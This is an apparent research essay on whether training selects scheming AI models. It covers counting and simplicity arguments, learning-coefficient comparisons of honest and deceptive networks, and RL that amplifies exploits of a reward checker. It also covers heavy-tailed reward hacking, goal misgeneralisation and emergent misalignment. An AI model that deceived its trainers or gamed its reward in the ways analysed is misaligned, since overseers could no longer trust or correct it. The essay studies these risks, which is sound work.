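Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* states the argument in terms of numbers. He defines a schemer as a model that seeks reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can do so with almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode. So "more" schemers than non-schemers do well, and, other things being equal, training should select a schemer.

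Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and finds a "hazy" version more persuasive. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the hazy version is not especially principled.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. For example, a network might be trained to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly every other sum. Yet networks trained on such examples learn to add numbers they have not seen.

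Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks by adding a reward for mistakes on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although poisoned solutions lay close by in parameter space.

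Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Treating the six faces of a die as equally likely gives each a probability of one in six, but treating every orientation in space as equally likely implies that the die should almost always come to rest on an edge or a corner.

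They also think a network is unlikely to have a separate component that stores its goal, because building a planner that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources and training usually does better by specialising. On their view, a goal is a description of a pattern in behaviour, so it makes little sense to count the goals a network might contain. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

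### Replies to the overfitting comparison

Hubinger replied that the comparison should count parameter settings rather than functions, because training searches over parameters and some functions have far more implementations than others. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A rule that needs only 100 bits leaves the other 900 free, so $2^{900}$ programs implement it. A table of arbitrary answers that needs all 1,000 bits has only one program. The rule therefore has $2^{400}$ times as many programs as $2^{500}$ different tables combined. Counting programs thus predicts that learners will generalise, as networks do.

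Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, applied this to goals. He argued that there are far more arbitrary goals than goals that amount to helpfulness. Equivalently, a program that takes its goal from whatever is in some unused part of memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. On this view, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same.

One of the essay's authors answered that a calculation weighted by the actual distribution of starting parameters does not rely on indifference and so isn't a counting argument, though this might be a matter of terminology. Hubinger was willing to count over the parameters of real networks but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it. The two sides therefore nearly agreed on what to calculate.

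They still disagree about how much to infer from the fact that networks generalise well. Another participant pointed to the coin game. When the coin was always at the right-hand edge, the agent learned to go right, but when the coin was moved in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to seek the coin rather than follow some bizarre rule that also fitted those episodes. Byrnes replied that this agent was incapable of scheming. A model that can scheme can perform well whatever its goal, because it can collect coins wherever they are while having a different goal.

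This weakens the comparison with overfitting. An overfitted network fails on fresh examples from the training distribution, so researchers can see that training tends to avoid such networks. A schemer would do well on those examples, so good scores on held-out data are not evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope refute the strict argument, which treats all goals as equally likely, but not a version that weights each kind of model by the volume of parameters that implement it.

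*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines a counting argument as one whose conclusion holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome. The posterior could provide such a reason.

### The same dispute in terms of the learning coefficient

Suppose honest and deceptive solutions have exactly the same training loss. The loss terms in the free energies then cancel. If there are $N_H$ separate honest solutions with coefficient $\lambda_H$ and $N_D$ deceptive ones with coefficient $\lambda_D$, the posterior odds in favour of honesty are roughly

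$$\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{deceptive})}\approx\frac{N_H}{N_D}\,n^{\Delta\lambda},\qquad \Delta\lambda=\lambda_D-\lambda_H .$$

This leaves out the multiplicities and the constant terms. With one honest solution, a thousand deceptive ones and a million samples, the odds are:

| $\Delta\lambda$ | $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ | Result after counting solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{12}$ | Honest by a billion to one |
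| 0.5 | 1,000 | Even |
| 0 | 1 | Deceptive by 1,000 to one |
| −2 | $10^{-12}$ | Deceptive by $10^{15}$ to one |

A gap of half a unit in $\lambda$ is enough to cancel a thousandfold difference in the number of solutions. The number of solutions determines the outcome only when the coefficients are nearly equal or that number is extremely large. Singular learning theory thus identifies $\Delta\lambda$ as the most important quantity but does not determine its sign.

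The formula also converts Hubinger's bits into units of $\lambda$. With a million samples, a gap of 1 in $\lambda$ equals about 20 bits. A bias of 10 bits towards deception would correspond to a gap of 0.5, and 10,000 bits to a gap of about 500.

If the aligned and deceptive solutions had equal loss and the deceptive one had the lower $\lambda$, more data would not help. Increasing the data from a million samples to a trillion squares the factor $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, which shifts the posterior further toward the simpler solution. In the case that worries Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the aligned solution has the lower loss, so the posterior eventually favors it as data increases.

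However, the assumption of equal loss is fragile. Suppose a deceptive model misjudges what training rewards on one token in a million, and each mistake adds 1 nat to its loss. Over a trillion tokens this adds a million nats, whereas a $\Delta\lambda$ of 2 contributes only about 55. If human raters occasionally reward a convincing falsehood, the honest model will instead have the higher loss, and even errors far too rare to notice could outweigh a large difference in simplicity.

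Byrnes's point about unused memory has a counterpart here. If a deceptive model's goal can vary continuously without affecting its behaviour in training, the parameters that specify the goal are flat directions and add nothing to $\lambda$. Suppose the honest model needs 40 precisely set parameters to specify its values, each adding one half to $\lambda$. The deceptive model can leave those 40 free but needs 10 others for its extra reasoning. Its $\lambda$ is lower by 15, and with a million samples the odds favour it by $10^{90}$ to one. If the values need only 10 parameters and the extra reasoning needs 40, the same odds favour the honest model.

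So freedom in the choice of goal can enter the calculation through the count or through $\lambda$, and it matters far more through $\lambda$. But it lowers $\lambda$ only if the goal can vary without changing the model's outputs on training data, which requires something like the separate goal component that Belrose and Pope consider unlikely. If the goal is spread across the machinery the model uses for ordinary tasks, changing the goal will also change the model's performance, so the directions that change the goal will not be flat.

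### Reasons for either sign

The main reason to expect a lower $\lambda$ for deception is that human values are complex. A deceptive model, like an aligned one, has to act on these values in training, but it might infer them from its knowledge of people, which any capable model needs. On Hubinger's account, deception itself also adds little complexity, because the model reuses a general ability to plan.

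One reason to expect the opposite is that an honest model can use the same knowledge of people through a pointer, so it needs neither a second goal nor the reasoning that connects that goal to good behaviour. If most training examples have an easy honest answer, reasoning from a hidden goal adds a mechanism that can fail.

$\lambda$ does not measure how long this reasoning takes. Extra reasoning raises $\lambda$ only if it requires more weights to have precise values. In a network with a fixed number of layers, reasoning about deception might also displace computation that would improve the answer, but that would raise the loss, not $\lambda$. Arguments that deception is slow therefore don't establish the sign of $\Delta\lambda$.

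Path dependence could make it less relevant whether the posterior favours honest or deceptive solutions, because training may not reach the solutions it favours. Even if honest solutions had far more posterior weight, training might have no easy path to them once the model had become deceptive.

### Why simple does not always mean short

In most of these arguments, a simple solution means one with a short description. *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) gives an example where the simpler solution is not the shorter one, because the Bayesian preference for low $\lambda$ also favours programs that tolerate errors.

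Murfet considers a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads the code of a program and runs it. He lets the machine misread a symbol of the code with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each reading. This makes the normally discrete space of programs continuous, so he can ask how quickly the output deteriorates as $\varepsilon$ grows, and therefore what the symbol contributes to $\lambda$.

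If a single misreading can spoil the answer, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The loss behaves like the square of this probability, so it grows like $\varepsilon^2$ and the symbol contributes 1/2. Now suppose the program runs its calculation three times and takes a majority vote, and each run reads the symbol once. The answer is wrong only if at least two of the readings are wrong, which has a probability of

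$$3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3 .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for a single run. The loss is flatter near zero, so the symbol contributes less to $\lambda$. Murfet proves that if a program with two possible symbols at some position still gives the right answer after up to $s$ misreadings there, on every input, then

$$\lambda\le\frac{1}{s+2}$$

when only that symbol varies. A symbol whose errors the program can't correct contributes at most 1/2, and one that survives a single misreading contributes at most 1/3. (In the voting example the loss grows like $\varepsilon^4$, so the contribution is actually 1/4.)

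A longer program can therefore be the simpler one. Suppose a program has 100 symbols that contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 50. A second program adds 20 symbols to organise a vote. If the contributions add up, and the vote protects the original 100 symbols but not the new ones, the second program's total is at most $100/3+10$, or about 43. The posterior favours the second program even though it is 20% longer and takes about three times as long to run.

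Even if the shortest deceptive program were shorter than the shortest honest one, the honest program might tolerate errors better and have the lower $\lambda$. A deceiver whose good behaviour depends on a single long chain of reasoning might be especially fragile, because one bad step could expose it. On the other hand, Murfet suggests that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might achieve a kind of error correction by taking control of its environment. An agent that can always correct its mistakes doesn't need every action to be exact. This would connect low $\lambda$ with goal-directed behaviour, which deceptive alignment requires, though the goal need not be a bad one.

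*Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops the note into a full mathematical treatment. It links error correction to upper bounds on the learning coefficient and argues that the geometry should also reflect other features of a program, such as whether it processes different parts of the input independently. Both works concern Bayesian learning over Turing machines. Murfet cautioned that nobody knew whether neural network training favors error correction. He thought one example might be "backup heads", which are attention heads in some transformers that take over when researchers switch off another head.

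### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Researchers can also try to measure directly how probable different networks are under the posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (who also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments) estimate how much of the parameter space around a trained network behaves almost identically, weighted by a prior such as the distribution of starting weights. This local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the prior would land in that region. If two networks fit the data and one's local volume is a million times the other's, a learner that picks at random among parameters that fit is a million times as likely to land near the one with the larger volume.

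The method moves outwards from the network's parameters in random directions until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount, then calculates a volume from the distances. In high dimensions, a few unusually long directions can account for nearly all the volume. With 1,000 parameters, a direction that extends 1% further adds about 21,000 times as much to the estimate. Random directions usually miss the longest ones, so the basic method often gives only a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose improved the method by using gradient information to choose directions that are likely to be long.

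They found that networks that overfitted and generalised badly had smaller local volumes than networks that generalised well. A count weighted by volume therefore favours the networks that training usually finds, as Hubinger had argued it should. The result also helps explain why training avoids solutions like Goldstein and colleagues' poisoned networks, even though those networks lie close by.

Extending the result to deception requires a further argument. A network that generalises badly gives wrong answers to ordinary questions, and Scherlis and Belrose's results suggest that this takes additional information. A deceptive model answers ordinary questions correctly and differs from an aligned one only in why it does so and in what it would do if it saw an opportunity. Its volume in parameter space could be smaller because of the extra reasoning, or larger because its goal is free to vary.

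### What a matched pair could show

An obvious experiment is to compare an honest network with one deliberately made deceptive. Both would need the same architecture and the same loss on the same data. A researcher would then estimate $\lambda$, or the local volume, for both networks, using the same sampler settings.

The estimates would have to be accurate. If both coefficients are near 500 and each estimate could be off by 2%, the gap could be off by 20, which with a million samples changes the odds by a factor of $10^{120}$. The experiment would then establish the sign of $\Delta\lambda$ only if the gap was larger than 20 or the two errors were similar enough to cancel.

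Even exact values of $\lambda$ would describe only two networks, whereas the likelihood of deception depends on all the honest and deceptive solutions. Suppose the deceptive network had a $\lambda$ of 520 and the honest one 500. This would not show that the posterior favours honesty, because the researchers might have built a needlessly complicated deceptive network, and a simpler one might have a $\lambda$ of 450. Measuring one network gives only an upper limit on the lowest $\lambda$ among networks of its kind. The most alarming result would be a deceptive network with a much lower $\lambda$ than any honest network researchers could find after a serious search.

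It would also matter how the researchers made the network deceptive. If they trained it to misbehave after a certain date, it might have learned only to recognise the date. If the measurement data all came from before that date, the bad behaviour might add little to $\lambda$, because the data would not contain the trigger. The researchers would then learn almost nothing about a model that behaves well because it is planning ahead. To represent deceptive alignment, the network would have to work out from its own goal that it should cooperate, and the researchers would need independent evidence that it did so.

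A series of pairs would be more informative than a single pair. According to Hubinger's simplicity argument, an honest model becomes more complex as its developers' wishes become more complicated, while a deceptive model's goal can stay just as simple. Researchers could train pairs on increasingly elaborate rules of conduct and check whether $\lambda_H$ rises faster than $\lambda_D$. A constant error in the estimates would not affect this comparison. If both coefficients rose at the same rate, that would suggest that the deceptive model also has to represent the rules in full, as the first reader of Hubinger's talk argued. If only $\lambda_H$ rose, that would be the first direct geometric support for the simplicity argument, at least for networks of that size and kind.

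## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Comparing $\lambda$ between an honest and a deceptive network concerns one round of learning from fixed data. Before release, developers also fine-tune a model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. This post-training violates several assumptions behind most macroscopic theories.

Watanabe's theorems assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, but in reinforcement learning the model's own actions produce its data. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 1% of tasks and the shortcut earns a high reward. Training might raise the rate to 5%, and the next batch of data would then contain five times as many shortcuts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that a theory of how training data shapes models will also have to cover cases where the model influences that data.

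The theorems also assume that the loss is derived from a likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training data. In reinforcement learning, the reward only scores an answer, and there may be no recorded correct answer to compare the model's answer with.

Theories of the posterior or of equilibrium also assume that the learner has trained long enough to settle, but fine-tuning can be very short. For instance, the alignment training that Claude Sonnet 5 designed used only about 2,400 examples.

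### The best policy under a penalty

The best bridge between these theories and reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model produces output $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward for it. Training looks for a new distribution over outputs, the policy $\pi$, that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

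The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of divergence from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

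$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Physicists call $\pi^*$ a Gibbs distribution with temperature $\beta$. (In the LLC estimate, the same letter stands for an inverse temperature.) Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. This posterior is a distribution over the outputs of one ideal model, whereas Watanabe's is over networks.

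The formula also has the same form as the tilted distribution that physicists use to study rare events. They tilt the probabilities to make a rare event common, and reinforcement learning can accidentally do the same to a rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of exploiting a bug in the program that scores its answers. The exploit earns one unit more reward than the other outputs, which all earn the same.

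| $\beta$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional exploit into the model's normal behaviour. A model that always uses the exploit diverges from the starting model by $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for this divergence is 1.38, which is more than the reward from the exploit. At $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the reward.

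An exploit's initial rarity gives little protection, because the penalty for making it common grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the value of $\beta$ at which it reaches 50% would fall only from about 0.072 to 0.048. If a behaviour earns extra reward, a test showing that it is extremely rare before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it will be rare afterwards. In principle, a developer could forecast the exploit's final probability from an estimate of its starting probability, but she would have to know which behaviour to look for and how much reward it earns.

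### Why training may miss the optimum

Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that the model produces during training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or about 1.6 million answers in total. If each answer had a one in a million chance of using a particular exploit, and training never changed this chance, there would be a 19% probability that the model never found the exploit. In practice, training on other answers would make the exploit more or less likely.

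Training may also end before the policy gets close to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. The optimum can also move, because developers fix faulty rewards and add new tasks, and some training methods adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence near a target. Near the threshold in the example, a small adjustment to $\beta$ would change the best policy completely.

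Many large training runs have no such penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its basic algorithm and cites reports of large-scale training that did the same. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite earlier experiments in which reward maximisation made text more repetitive and less fluent.

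When several strategies earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the path of training. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it initially picks one valid strategy 60% of the time, another valid strategy 30% of the time and an invalid one 10% of the time. With a vanishingly small penalty, the two valid strategies keep their 2:1 ratio and end up at 67% and 33%. With no penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategy that was more likely at the start.

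This is mildly reassuring about exploits on problems that the model can often solve legitimately, because an exploit that earns the same reward is much less likely at first and should stay rare. But on a problem the model can't solve legitimately, an exploit may be the only strategy that earns any reward, and training will reinforce it whenever the model produces it. Harder training problems could therefore lead to more exploits, even with the same scoring program.

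Korbak and colleagues also concede that their Bayesian view does not yet explain some facts about real training, such as Anthropic researchers' finding that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The worked example fixes the exploit's advantage at one unit. If the errors in a reward can be very large, the penalty may fail altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. They call the error heavy-tailed if

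$$e^{tx}\,P(X>x)\to\infty\quad\text{as }x\to\infty,\text{ for every }t>0,$$

which means that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the starting model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like with a divergence as small as you like.

Suppose the chance of a reward error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, because $10^{-5}\times 10^6=10$. Its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015 nats. The policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, and its answers are on average no more useful.

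This is an awkward case for anyone who monitors training through aggregate quantities. The average reward looks excellent and the divergence is almost zero, yet a handful of extreme outputs explains the whole improvement. In terms of the Gibbs formula, $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at any $\beta$, so there is no best policy for training to approach. (Real models produce outputs of limited length, so their rewards do have a maximum, but it may be high enough to cause the same trouble.)

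The penalty can work well even with an imperfect reward if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

They then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On text from a chat model, Starling's rewards roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. A model that produced the search's best result 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, and doing so would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model.

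This suggests that the error in such reward models is light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is independent of the true value, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. They also do not claim that training would find the low-divergence policies in their proof. A bounded reward prevents this failure. Much of today's training on mathematics, for example, scores each answer as right or wrong, so the error can't exceed one unit. An ordinary exploit like the one in the table is still possible with a bounded reward.

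### The geometry of regret

The Gibbs formula describes what the best policy does but not which network training will produce. Singular learning theory might fill this gap, and Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend it to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret,

$$G(w)=R_{\max}-R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the expected total reward with parameters $w$ and $R_{\max}$ is the highest achievable value. Each sample is a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of one episode. Since different versions of the policy produced the trajectories, they don't come from one distribution. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling:

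$$G_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_i \rho_i(w)\,g(\tau_i).$$

The weight $\rho_i(w)$ is the probability of the $i$-th trajectory under policy $w$ divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, and $g(\tau_i)$ is the regret for that episode.

They then define a posterior proportional to $e^{-nG_n(w)}$ times the prior, and prove that its free energy has the familiar form

$$F_n(U)=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+o_P(\log n),$$

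where $w_0$ is the local minimum of regret inside the region $U$ and the last term grows more slowly than $\log n$. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore beat a complex one with lower regret until enough episodes have accumulated.

The proof requires that no episode can receive more reward than the best achievable average from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The condition fails for a gamble that gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, because a lucky episode receives twice the average. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the formula needs a further condition, which must be checked in each case. Simple, misaligned policies are likely to be only locally optimal, so the theory is least certain in the case that matters most for alignment. The proof also takes the sequence of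 policies as given, whereas in real training each policy depends on the earlier episodes.

Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse's policy typically went through three phases:

| What the mouse does | Average estimated LLC |
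|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

The policy stayed in each phase for a long time, then changed quickly. At each change, regret fell and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning often proceeds in stages, so the rise in the LLC is the more informative result. The averages come from 25 training runs, and the LLC estimates varied a lot in the later phases, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last.

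If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have had the wrong goal, although it often reached the cheese. The estimates, taken at face value, imply that $\lambda$ differs by about 203 between the last two phases. If the corner-seeking policy's regret were higher by 0.01, the formula would put the crossover at about 250,000 episodes; if it were higher by only 0.001, at about 3 million. This regret gap depends on how often the cheese is somewhere other than the corner. Earlier work found that when the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner even when the cheese was placed elsewhere afterward.

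Elliott and colleagues suggest that a similar preference for simplicity could favour power-seeking. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them because that is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each, even if the separate strategies would earn more reward. They report no experiment testing this.

They also say that nobody has worked out how their posterior relates to gradient descent, a question that is also open in supervised learning. Moving from the grid to language models would add another problem, because the weights in $G_n$ multiply over every action. If a new policy makes each of 10,000 tokens just 0.1% more likely, the whole answer gets a weight of about 22,000, and a few answers could dominate the estimate. On the grid, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and draw the policy on a map, so they didn't need the LLC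 to find out what the mouse was doing. In the last phase, the LLC gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, so a change in the LLC need not mean a change in behaviour.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers already have a macroscopic theory of reinforcement learning that works at large scale, though only for average performance. Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate, the share of answers that a checker marks correct, with an S-shaped curve:

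$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after training with compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches. Training achieves half the possible gain at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B=2$, close to the value for their best method, training achieves 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

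They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. Laws like these let a developer compare methods in small runs before paying for a large one.

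The curve predicts the pass rate on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues leave open how well a model will do on other kinds of problems. With small batches, they saw scores on other benchmarks stop improving while this pass rate was still rising. The curve also doesn't separate genuine solutions from exploits that the checker accepts. If a model learned to exploit the checker on 1% of problems, the pass rate would rise by at most one percentage point, which is within the error in the curve's ceiling.

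Cheng and colleagues show how much can change outside the measured average. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues also derive scaling curves from their theory of strategies and find that the accuracy of the curves' forecasts varies with the training data and the kind of task.

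They also counted how many problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, this number often fell even though success on a single attempt had risen. For example, a model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time will almost certainly solve both within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, average success on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

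Training also made some rare successes more common. On a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. An average therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning has made a rare useful or dangerous behaviour more or less common.

Cheng and colleagues' analysis of Qwen's written reasoning suggests why. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. The starting model may use some of these strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

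### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

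Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or unpopular aesthetic preferences, and by reinforcement learning in which a model learns to exploit its reward. The reinforcement learning result suggests that learning an exploit like the one in the worked example could affect a model's behavior well beyond the training task.

Emergent misalignment is a good test for macroscopic theories because the change in the model's behaviour is broad and can look sudden. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who studied this change using order parameters, the quantities physicists use to tell one phase from another. They found that the model's behaviour shifted well after the size of the gradient peaked. If this pattern is reliable, a developer could watch for the peak and stop training before the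 model began to misbehave.

Gradient spikes and turns in the direction of weight changes may not be reliable signals of a change in behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment, but the only clear gradient spike within a phase appeared to be spurious. The direction of the weight changes turned sharply at about step 200, but this did not match the change in behaviour. In later phases, the direction oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse. They tested these signals on one model and mostly on one dataset, and did not test order parameters of the kind Arnold and Lörch used.

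Their experiment also shows how easily such a study can mislead. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to further bad advice. Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

Researchers also want to know why a model becomes broadly misaligned when misbehaving on one task would be enough to fit the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong training run that was better aligned in general and fit the narrow data at least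 as well.

Singular learning theory offers a natural explanation. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine must distinguish medical questions from others, so it may need more precisely set weights and have a higher $\lambda$. In that case, the posterior favours the broad solution if both solutions fit the data equally well. However, this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and training might find the broad solution first for reasons other than a difference in $\lambda$.

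Li and colleagues made the most successful prediction so far, using a macroscopic quantity that does not come from physics. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activations on the fine-tuning data and on 822 test prompts, then calculated how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

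The correlation of −0.73 is probably stronger than a developer would get for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They also selected prompts that lend themselves to harmful answers.

They found that the form of the data matters as well as its content. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. Their results also count against the idea that a single direction in the activations represents misalignment in every model. When they took such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

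Li and colleagues' method predicts where the misbehaviour will be worst, but they developed it after researchers had found that narrow fine-tuning could cause broad misbehaviour. No macroscopic theory seems to have predicted that beforehand, and Li and colleagues say Betley's team discovered it by accident. Murfet came closest in 2024, when he worried that good conduct might be a shallower pattern than capability and might break when the data change. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly cited evidence that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. But neither warning specified that fine-tuning on insecure code would cause harmful answers to unrelated questions, or implied that presenting the same code as educational would prevent them.
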